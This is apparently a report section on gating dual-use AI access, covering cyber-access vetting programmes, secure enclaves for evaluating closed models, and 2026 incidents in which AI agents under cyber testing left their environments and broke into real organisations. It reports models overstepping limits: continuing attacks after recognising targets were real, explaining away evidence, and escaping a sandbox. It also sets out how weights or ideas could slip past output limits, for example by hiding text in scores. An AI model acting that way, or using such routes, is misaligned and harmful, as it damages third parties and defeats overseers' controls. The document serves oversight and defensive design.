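Suppose an independent researcher applies for Daybreak Blue to test whether coding agents can break out of the isolated environments where safety groups run them.

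OpenAI first requires applicants to secure their accounts. They need a paid plan and must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables password logins and codes sent by text or email. They register two ways of signing in, one of them a physical security key. The secret stored on the key can't leave the device, so applicants can't give it away on a fake login page. Applicants who lose every sign-in method and their recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

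She can start the identity check only after that, and it must also show that she is at least 18. OpenAI also considers her intended use, the risk and whether she could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so passing the check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI publishes no scores or minimum standards. If it approves her, she must agree not to attack systems without authorisation.

If she joins a small company that does the same tests, and the company applies, it follows the longer process set out in OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The last column is a judgement about what each step leaves unresolved.

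| Step | What happens | What OpenAI still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Application | An administrator describes the company, its skills and the planned work | Whether the plans are true |
| Business check | Persona, an identity-verification company, checks the business | Who will send the requests |
| Decision | OpenAI decides whether the company qualifies for Blue, Red or both | Whether its work will change |
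| Set-up | The administrator switches access on for chosen staff or an internal project | Whether a colleague is sharing a login |
| Use | Staff send requests, and in some products must first turn Daybreak on | What they do with the answers |

Access is off by default even after approval. This default would suit a research group too, because staff can leave special permissions off during routine work, which leaves reviewers fewer unusual requests to read. For Red, the company must use single sign-on, which lets it revoke a departing employee's access in one place. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

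OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls but doesn't say what triggers an investigation. It is more specific about account security. According to OpenAI, an individual can lose approval by turning off Advanced Account Security or removing her only valid hardware key, and has to verify her identity again after fixing the problem. She can also lose approval for breaking the rules. OpenAI doesn't list changing employers as a reason for ending approval, although she could move to a company that sells spyware and still pass the identity and security key checks.

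### Refusals without reasons

In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" for access and argued that no company should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. But applicants who fail can't find out which criterion they missed. OpenAI's support staff can't explain the checks behind a refusal or override it. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

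OpenAI has also removed approved users by mistake. After finding a fault in its verification process, it revoked access for an undisclosed number of individual Blue users and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. One of them reported in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* that the new application had ended in a message that the identity check had failed or the account was ineligible.

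Two other users describe the same message. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, the applicant had passed the identity check and said that Anthropic's programme had accepted them at once. The user in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* had been approved since April, but a work address couldn't meet the new security rule. OpenAI's support staff suggested applying from a personal account, but that application failed. These three complaints show that an honest person can lose access and have no way to correct the error, but the programme has thousands of users, so they don't show how common such failures are.

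Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the error rate of its vetting, because its accounts of the programme give no figures for applications, refusals, waiting times or people removed for abuse. In April the company said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates from the leading models, but it gave no numbers either. The earlier calculation for screening 1,000 researchers therefore had to use invented error rates. OpenAI could make real ones available by publishing how many people it rejects, how many of those it later accepts and how many approved users it removes for misuse.

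### Third-party platforms and zero data retention

Some businesses have zero-retention agreements, under which the developer deletes each request and answer after processing it. Others use models through another company's platform. Both arrangements make misuse harder to detect. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models in these cases because it would know less about the user, their systems and the purpose of the request.

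Retention matters because a harmful project can look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Someone might spread an attack over 40 sessions that each resemble routine testing. A filter that checks each request separately and keeps no record could detect the attack only from a single request. Platforms create the blind spot described earlier for biology requests, because thousands of users can look like one customer.

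OpenAI forbids approved companies to pass Daybreak access to customers. Instead, security firms such as Accenture and CrowdStrike use the models on their clients' behalf, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). OpenAI began selling both tiers through Amazon's Bedrock platform on 11 August, but customers there still need OpenAI's approval, according to its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). The identifiers OpenAI lists for Bedrock are for GPT-5.6 models, a generation behind those it offers directly.

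Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic has required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI is trying to avoid such a rule with a system called Private Safety Processing, which its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) described. The customer keeps the requests and answers on its own servers, or stores them with OpenAI under an encryption key that OpenAI's staff don't have. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. By November, OpenAI generally required the system for zero-retention projects that used GPT-6 Cyber.

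This compromise would suit a safety group that handles confidential data, but it works better against a rogue employee than against a dishonest organisation, because the customer investigates the alert using its own records and chooses whether to share them. OpenAI can suspend the account, but it can't read the requests to find out what happened. An honest group that wants to appeal a suspension may have to hand over the material it was trying to keep private.

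### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic runs a similar programme. An early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers the programme has had since October.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
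| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models. In April, Anthropic had reserved the first Mythos model for about 50 organisations. Now a freelance bug hunter with a paid plan, a passport and a phone that can take a selfie can apply to use a successor, though with tighter safeguards than a red team would get. This is more generous than OpenAI's policy, which gives individuals fewer refusals only on older models.

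Anthropic also gives applicants better information. It lists the evidence it wants, gives applicants for a higher tier access to a lower one while they wait, and lets those it rejects reapply after seven days. However, it doesn't guarantee its target times, and like OpenAI it gives no figures for refusals or abuse. An earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* page also listed possible reasons for refusal. These included a risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or legally compel the organisation to share its access, and a customer base consisting mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies.

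For the higher tiers, Anthropic wants staff to have background checks and to use devices that their organisation controls. Administrators can add only people from the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the limit. Rules like these address the overly broad permission behind the April leak. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a safety researcher who gets it still has no exemption for work on AI development.

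### Why ask who the user is?

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich argues that a filter that gives everyone the same answer is bound to fail when the danger of a request depends on who is asking and why. Refusing such requests blocks honest specialists, while answering them lets an attacker break a forbidden question into ordinary ones and assemble the answers. Users can explain who they are and why they are asking, but an explanation is easier to fake than a passport or a professional licence.

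Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and setting a check for each. In his biology example, basic knowledge needs no check, laboratory protocols for gene editing need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate. An identity check can cost less than $2 per user. He estimates that checking everyone who asks about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests, which he thinks a company would accept. The burden would be much heavier for virologists, who would face the check all day.

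Wybitul's strongest argument concerns requests that a developer already refuses. Adding a check takes nothing away from honest users, since anyone who dislikes it can decline it and be refused as before. He adds that safety need not suffer if the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This is too optimistic, because a few adversaries will pass and get answers that the uniform filter would have denied them.

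In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, screening 1,000 researchers admitted about 950 honest people for each compromised one. At that ratio, opening a tier is worthwhile if one compromised user does less than 950 times as much harm as one honest user does good. That seems very likely for help with malware analysis and very unlikely for help with a pandemic virus. This is a good reason to have separate tiers for separate subjects, as both companies do, instead of a single approval that covers every subject.

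### Objections to access tiers

A thief who takes over an approved account gains its privileges. Hardware keys are a strong defence when a person signs in, but an agent may run for two days with nobody at the keyboard, and software often identifies itself with an access key that anyone can copy. Anthropic's approach suits agents better. It requires organisations in the top two tiers to turn off these access keys, and from 15 December it will stop allowing them in Defense Access as well. Instead, the organisation's own cloud system confirms the software's identity and obtains short-lived credentials for it.

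Checks made before access is granted do little to stop an honest user who later changes purpose, as in the earlier example of the threatened researcher. Wybitul's identity checks would at least leave a record for investigators and might deter some people.

Tiers also favour large institutions, which have compliance staff, certificates and an account manager to call. OpenAI's Red tier excludes individuals. Anthropic has reduced this problem by accepting evidence of good work in place of size. A security firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which a small, talented team could earn. A small firm with no such credit and no recognised accreditation or membership needs, among other things, a year-old registration and two testers with professional certificates. Wybitul acknowledges that some countries don't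 offer the certificates his scheme would require, and suggests manual approval for researchers there.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. Vetting attaches a user's real name to everything she asks, and the developer may keep a record of unfixed vulnerabilities that would be valuable to a thief. Developers should store identity documents separately from requests and let investigators connect the two only after an alert.

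These objections support better checks and an appeal process more than they support uniform refusals, which push blocked specialists towards open-weight models.

### An illustration of tiers for research agents

A similar scheme for AI research would have to limit the model's capability, computing power and autonomy, as well as which questions it answers. A more capable model gives a spy a greater advantage over what is openly available, and more computing power lets a group run more experiments. An agent that works unattended can go far wrong before anyone checks. The table is an illustration that no developer has adopted.

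| Tier | Capability | Computing power | Longest run without human review | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Models on general sale, with normal limits | Whatever the user pays for | No special limit | Payment details |
| Verified | The same models, with the limit on AI development lifted | 2,400 chip-hours per project | 48 hours | Identity, employer, hardware key, one-page plan |
| Trusted | The best unreleased model, with biology and cyber filters on | 24,000 chip-hours per project | 12 hours | All of the above, plus background checks, named staff and a monitor that the group can't turn off |
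| Evaluator | Any model, with the safeguards under test switched off | Agreed for each test | Constant supervision | All of the above, plus keys handed over in person |

The Verified tier's limits match the August study by Chen and colleagues, so a nonprofit could use the tier to repeat the agents' work on all ten failures. The group would only have to buy a few security keys and write a page about the project to get the best model on sale without the limit on AI development.

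Agents get less autonomy in the higher tiers because a stronger model gets more done in an hour and an unreleased one has had less testing. This would annoy groups that want to leave an agent running over a weekend. A developer could allow longer runs after a few months without problems.

A single scale of access tiers is still too crude for some groups. A theorist may need the strongest model but very few chips, while a team that trains many small models may need many chips but not the strongest model. Developers should be able to limit model access and computing power separately, much as OpenAI lets a company turn Daybreak on for one project and off for another.

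A limit on chip-hours would be harder to enforce than one on agents or text, because the developer can count the agents and the text they produce but would usually need the cloud company's logs to count chip-hours. For groups that rent their own hardware, a cap on the number of agents working at once, perhaps five as in the August study, may be more practical.

### Why proof of ownership has no equivalent in research

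Most dangerous requests in cybersecurity involve a particular target that somebody owns. A company can prove that it controls a website by adding a code to the site's DNS records. If it hires a tester, it can sign an authorization that names the systems and the dates. Whether an attack is legitimate or a crime depends on the owner's permission, which an AI developer can in principle check.

In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on users' promises. Anthropic wants in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorisation. In OpenAI's React example, neither the model nor the company checks who owns the live address. OpenAI could add such a check and require it for the riskiest requests.

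Nobody can do this for an experiment that makes a small model learn faster. The group owns the chips, the data and the model, so its paperwork would be in order whether it planned to study deception or to sell the method to a rival. The harm depends on how someone uses the result later, perhaps after the project has ended and the account has closed.

Cybersecurity also has professional certificates, public credit for finding flaws and rules for reporting them. A developer vetting safety researchers would have to judge them by their publications, references and funding instead. These criteria would favour people who are already well known, and they are better evidence of what a researcher has done than of what she will do next.

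Victims provide another check on security testers. A tester who strays onto the wrong network may set off an alarm, and the network's owner can complain to the developer. If a researcher uses an agent to improve a rival's model, the rival has no reason to complain and nobody else notices, so the developer would have to find the misuse by examining the research.

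## Secure enclaves for research on closed models

To catch misuse of a research agent, a developer has to examine the research itself. The developer can do this in a secure enclave, where experiments run only after it approves them and researchers never hold the weights.

### How an approved experiment runs

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a closed model's activations change when it lies. The team has 2,000 private test questions and a short program that compares the activations in every layer, which requires grey-box access (AL2). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for testing a model's answers that would also suit this team.

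The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each processor during manufacture, and the processor derives a private signing key from them. The chipmaker also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine processor. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a second, temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. An administrator at the cloud company who looks at that memory from outside the enclave should see only scrambled data.

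The team and the developer then need to know which software is running, since a malicious program could send the weights to the team or the questions to the developer. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes. The team and the developer each compare the hashes with the values they expect, a step called remote attestation. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

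A matching hash is reassuring only if people know what software produced it. Trask and colleagues therefore want all the software above the chip's own firmware to come from public source code that always compiles to identical files. Anyone could then rebuild the software and check the hash, and one honest person who got a different result could expose a substitution.

The developer sends the weights only after these checks, through an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The team sends its questions the same way.

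The team can't develop its program by trial and error on the real model, so the developer first supplies a mock version with the same interface and invented contents. Both sides then review the finished program, and the enclave runs it only if both approve. Either side may hide parts of its own code if those parts use only operations from an agreed list. The list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection.

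The two sides also agree beforehand which outputs will leave the enclave and who will receive them. This team might get one accuracy figure for each of 100 layers, but none of the activations. A shared log records each step, and the enclave then shuts down and deletes what it held.

### Trials with Anthropic and Google

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, November 2024) describes the first trial of this kind. OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. OpenMined's program PySyft handled the submissions and approvals. The enclave used an Nvidia H100, the first AI chip to support this protection.

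The trial used only public material, with GPT-2, a model from 2019, standing in for Claude and five rows of a biology dataset standing in for the institute's confidential questions. With everyone on one call, the group took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the evaluation. Moving the files, running the program and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a less precise figure of under two hours for the run. Trask and colleagues also planned to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission, but they published no figure.

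Tests with real secrets came two years later. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that outside groups had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with questions that Google could not see. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In a separate run, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither group could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

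The pilot's main purpose was to keep test questions out of future training data. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research that found strong evidence of test questions leaking into the training data of roughly half of 31 models. Their technical report gives no scores for Gemini and no running time, so it is evidence that the procedure works but not that evaluators learned anything they could not have learned through an ordinary interface.

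The arrangement also gave Google strong protection for its weights, while AVERI still had to trust Google considerably to keep its questions secret. Google could not easily run Gemini using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts kept to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chipmaker would have to collude to break it, but here AVERI wanted to hide its questions from the cloud company itself.

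Google took a modest risk by choosing Flash-Lite, which fitted on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and had been on general sale for about a year. No developer has yet reported putting its best unreleased model into an enclave for outside researchers.

Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $10.9 million over two years to OpenMined for enclaves and PySyft in frontier model evaluations. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and intends to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

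### The cost in speed

Both accounts of the trials, citing Nvidia, put the loss of speed on an H100 at less than 5%. Other measurements vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger loss on the same type of Google machine as the Gemini pilot used. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200 chip. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they also report some high ones.

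| Work | Chips | Loss of speed in protected mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests at a fixed rate, two models | One H100 | 15% and 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Answering requests, well-tuned software | One to eight B200s | Under 1% to about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, untuned software | One B200 | About 35% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |

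(Wang and colleagues state their losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Those figures are the extra time that the same job would take.)

The calculations are about as fast as usual. The delay comes from encrypting the data that passes between the processor and the AI chip, and between one AI chip and another. On a B200, each instruction from the processor takes about 12 microseconds longer. Well-tuned software avoids most of this added time by sending a long sequence of instructions at once.

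Research code often can't do that, because a program that studies a model's internals may have to stop after each layer to copy or change the activations. The 35% loss may therefore be a better guide for an interpretability team than the 1% loss. Nvidia's tools for measuring where a program spends its time also stop tracing the chip in protected mode, because detailed timings could reveal secrets. That would make it hard for the team to find out why its code was slow.

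Even so, the delay is affordable. At the H100 figures, a job that normally costs $10,000 in rented chips would cost about $12,000.

Model size is a harder limit. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model would fit in a single machine with some memory to spare. Larger models need several machines, a setup that Asad and Grunseid did not test and that Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

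### Enclaves, supervised rooms and hosted models

A hardware enclave is one of several ways to let someone work on a model without giving it to them.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What the researcher can do | Who can see the researcher's work | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted interface | The developer's or a cloud company's servers | Send requests and use whatever other functions the interface offers | The developer, unless it agrees not to look | Very little |
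| Hardware enclave | Protected chips that either side can rent | Run programs that both sides have approved | The developer sees the parts of the code that aren't blacked out | Review of each program |
| Supervised room | The developer's site | Read documents or use a terminal under escort | The developer | Travel and screening |
| Work inside the laboratory | The developer's own systems | Whatever the account permits | The developer | Screening, and long absences from the group |

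None of these arrangements requires the researcher to hold the weights. A developer that only wants to keep its weights to itself could offer an ordinary hosted interface, which Charnock and colleagues note can also provide some white-box methods. The special hardware is more useful to the researcher, who can use it to hide test questions from the developer and check that the agreed program ran. It also helps a developer whose model must run on a machine that someone else controls.

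The approval process works without special hardware. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion put data from its recommendation system on a secure server, and outside researchers wrote their analysis code using mock data. Dailymotion reviewed the code and ran it on the real data, which the researchers never saw. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. A developer could run a safety group's code on its own servers in the same way, if the group trusted the developer to use the right model and report the real result.

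### What an output limit can stop

An enclave is only as secure as the rules for what may leave it. One simple rule is a daily limit on the amount of data. (Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the traffic leaving the systems that hold its weights.)

Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the developer lets one gigabyte a day leave the enclave. If *S* is the size of the model and *L* the daily limit, copying it out takes

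*S* / *L* = 1,000 GB / 1 GB per day = 1,000 days.

By then the model would be nearly three years old. If open-weight models catch up in about four months, even a limit of eight gigabytes a day would make the theft pointless for most purposes.

A thief could shorten the wait from 1,000 days to 250 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, though the copy would be somewhat worse. Ten accounts with separate limits could then finish in 25 days. The limit therefore has to cover the total data leaving the model's servers, not each account separately.

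The limit also has to be much lower for text, since a gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens. If an exchange takes up 10 kilobytes, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would total 1.5 gigabytes, and a spy could collect that much text for distillation in two days. With a limit of 10 megabytes a day, collecting it would take 150 days, and copying the weights would take 274 years.

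The type of output also matters. Charnock and colleagues warn that someone with activations and gradients might be able to work out parts of the model, in extreme cases even its weights. The university team's 100 accuracy figures are much safer than 100 small files of activations, though both might be well under the limit.

No practical limit on output size will stop a research idea from leaving the enclave. A 2,000-word description of a new training method takes up about 12 kilobytes, or roughly 0.1% of a 10-megabyte limit. Even if the developer releases only scores, a malicious program could hide the description in them. A score with four decimal places can carry about 13 bits, so about 7,200 scores would be enough.

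A spy may not need to hide anything. Someone who designed an experiment already knows the method and only needs to learn whether it works on the best model. If the method raises a score from 60 to 80, a rival would pay for those two numbers. An honest researcher needs to publish the same numbers, so the developer can't withhold them without making the experiment useless.

### Weak points in the hardware

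Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors. Some used indirect signs such as timing, some disturbed the chip to cause errors, and others recovered data left in the processor's internal buffers. Chipmakers have fixed many of these flaws, and Trask and colleagues argue that this history has made the technology more mature. They also warn that larger clusters create new vulnerabilities, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal how a developer built its model.

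Physical access is a particular problem. In October 2025 a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. With such a key, a thief could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and receive the weights in readable form. Intel and AMD say their products do not defend against such attacks. *Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, now looks too confident in stating that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory.

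A developer should therefore keep the machine in its own building or with a cloud company it trusts, never in the outside group's offices. This makes the weights much safer, but it leaves the researcher's questions on a machine that the developer or the cloud company controls.

Everyone also has to trust the chipmaker, which writes the lowest layer of software and keeps it secret. Users can at least refuse to work with chips that run an outdated version.

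### Leaks, diversion and infiltration

An enclave works best against leaks of the weights. Researchers never have a copy of the model, so a careless one can't leave it on a laptop or post it on a forum. A thief would have to break the hardware's security, smuggle data past the output limit or find an accomplice at the developer. Anything researchers are allowed to take out of the enclave can still leak.

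An enclave's protection against diversion to capabilities or weapons work depends on how well the developer reviews each program. Remote attestation can prove that the approved program ran, but not why the researcher wanted to run it. The list of permitted operations prevents hidden code from sending data out, but it could include all the arithmetic needed to train a better coding model. Someone who understands the experiment therefore has to read it and judge whether it fits the stated project. If the developer checks only that programs don't copy the weights, a group could regularly use the enclave for capabilities research.

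A hostile person with approved access is even harder to stop, because they can propose a respectable experiment, run it properly and pass on the result. The log would help investigators reconstruct what happened, but only after someone became suspicious. The enclave helps more against stolen accounts, however. A thief with a researcher's password could submit a program but could not run it until the developer approved it, and a reviewer who knew the project might ask the real researcher about it.

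These protections suit studying a model better than using one as a research agent. A group that uses an agent for the group's own research needs long answers, working code and detailed advice to leave the enclave throughout the day, and those outputs are most of what a spy would want.

### What researchers would give up

Human approval of experiments takes more time than the computing. The agents in the August study by Chen and colleagues tried about 150 methods for each failure over up to 48 hours. If each method had needed a 28-minute session like the one in the 2024 trial, the approvals would have taken 70 hours, with staff from both sides present. Later approvals would probably go faster than the first, but Charnock and colleagues list the need for everyone to be online at once as an obstacle to wider use. *Double Blind Evals* also names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

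A developer could avoid most of this by approving a range of experiments once. For the university team, the approval might cover any set of test questions and any comparison of activations, as long as only accuracy figures leave the enclave. The team could then run hundreds of variations without another meeting. This would suit well-defined projects, but an agent that invents a new training method every half hour would soon go outside the approved range.

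An agent inside an enclave would also lack unrestricted internet access. The agents in the August study searched the web before choosing a method, but an enclave has to block or tightly restrict outgoing messages because a search query could carry secrets out. Even an error message counts as output. The group could keep the agent outside and submit only its finished experiments, or load papers and software into the enclave in advance. Both would work for many projects, though the agent would be slower to fix a program that worked on the mock model but crashed on the real one.

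Many researchers would mind the loss of confidentiality more. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could read the evaluation code, though not the dataset. A safety group looking for signs of deception may have good reason to hide its method, because a developer that knows the method could train the model to pass. The group may also have an unpublished idea that the developer's researchers would like to use. Contracts can forbid this, but a breach would be very hard to prove.

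Requiring the developer's approval also lets the developer block research. Beers and Toner point out that, in every use of OpenMined's system up to early 2025, the owner of the model or data could refuse any question. A company might reject an experiment because the result could embarrass it, but claim the reason was security. Beers and Toner suggest that a law could require companies to accept important projects, and cite a proposed US law under which the National Science Foundation would vet studies of social media companies.

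Blacked-out code and hidden questions address some of these objections, but they make diversion easier. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff asked about weapons and read the answers, and Google could not see the questions or the answers. The risk was small because the model was old and on general sale, and the evaluator was known. With an unreleased model whose safeguards are off, the same secrecy would let a dishonest evaluator ask for working malware without the developer noticing.

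An independent reviewer could read the experiment on the developer's behalf and promise not to share it. The reviewer would need to know enough about AI research to recognise diverted work, and most people with that knowledge already work for a developer or for a group that might apply. A safeguard classifier inside the enclave could raise an alarm without revealing the text, much as OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does, but it would be better at spotting malware than at judging the purpose of a training method.

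For ordinary safety projects, it may be enough for the developer to see the code after a delay. The group could put an encrypted copy of its full code in the shared log and give the developer the key when it publishes, or after a year at the latest. An honest group would lose little by revealing its code at that point. The developer could then check whether the work matched the approved project, although a rival might already have been using a stolen result for months.

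## Test-site breaches and OpenAI's embedded assessors

In spring 2026, AI agents under test at a security contractor reached the open internet and broke into the systems of real organisations. Nobody noticed the earliest break-ins for about three months. The danger in this case came from the agents being tested, whereas an enclave protects a model from the people who study it.

### One contractor and four developers

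The contractor, Irregular, builds and hosts environments for testing how well AI models can hack. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes a Tel Aviv company of about 35 people that was founded in 2023 by a former IBM researcher and a former Google employee and has raised $80 million from investors. Irregular is also on RUSI's taskforce on secure access. It would very likely pass any check on identity, employment or ownership, and nothing about the incidents suggests bad faith.

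In the tests, a model received a fictional scenario and had to find information hidden on another machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models also ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions, since the tests were meant to measure their full ability. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated those systems as part of the exercise.

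Anthropic discovered its breaches only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a total of three organisations. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, and contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

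Similar reports followed from other developers. The table includes the Hugging Face attack for comparison.

| Model's developer | Who ran the environment | What was wrong with it | Known result | Developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | An unknown software flaw let agents out | Hugging Face breached | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Internet left on by mistake | Three organisations breached | 30 July |
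| OpenAI | Irregular | Internet left on by mistake | One website breached | 4 August |
| OpenAI and another laboratory | UK AISI | Internet on deliberately, without clear rules for its use | 19 events outside the permitted scope | 4 August (OpenAI) |
| Meta | Irregular | Internet left on by mistake | One outside service breached | 5 August |
| Google | Irregular | The same fault, according to Irregular | Three companies' systems breached | September |

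Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Irregular declined to answer when a journalist asked on 7 August whether other clients had the problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google confirmed its own case six weeks later.

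Published accounts differ on when the incidents happened and who gave the warning. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May and reports that Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April and says that it told Irregular. Both accounts of the warning may be right if Irregular checked its other clients' tests after hearing from Anthropic. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic contacted it.

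The breaches exposed problems with the models' behaviour as well as with supplier management. Constantin concludes that they were a supplier-management problem because they came from one misconfigured environment, and that they would have been a problem of model capabilities if four laboratories had lost control of four models. But in all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system it was attacking was real, and it carried on. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later it also named two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

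Nobody lied in this case. A specialised company made one mistake in its settings, and the agents' actions then led to the breach. This matters to anyone deciding whom to trust with an agent, because the screening calculations for spies and false identities assume that someone is dishonest.

### How quickly testers noticed

Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally had software review a sample of the records afterwards. Six bad runs are easy to miss that way. If a reviewer had read a random 5% of all the runs, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

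1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%,

and the reviewer would still have been reading about a break-in that had already happened.

UK AISI did much better. It gave agents live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI (2026), the tests began on 25 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

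The institute took three days to find a problem in an environment that was open by design, while Irregular and Anthropic took about three months to find one in an environment they believed was closed. Testers who know a connection exists have a reason to watch it. But the institute was slower to tell the developer, informing OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

### New rules for outside testers

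Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had let them resume under a set of practices, which it published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has asked every organisation that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, and it says it follows them itself.

By default, a cyber test now runs in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model. The access keys are kept outside that environment, and the tester verifies this setup before every evaluation. If a test requires internet access, Anthropic and the tester first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope.

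Before the test, the tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment and try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester must also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent that can't complete its task often looks for another way. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model turned to real targets after failing to reach its fictional one.

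The prompt has to state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if someone leaves a connection open. If the prompt says "You do not have internet access" instead, an open connection makes that statement false, and a model that believes it may conclude that a real website it has found must be imaginary.

Finally, a monitor given the permitted scope tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. This is probably the most valuable rule, because it can still work when somebody has misapplied all the others.

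In a post of 4 August, OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees on their scope, and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also set expectations for isolation, handling credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test, and reporting incidents. These are the right subjects, but the list doesn't give evaluators specific requirements to follow. Meanwhile, Irregular was writing a paper on containment, and Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

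OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular. That seems reasonable, because few companies do this work and a replacement might have a similar fault that nobody has found yet.

### Containment at a small research group

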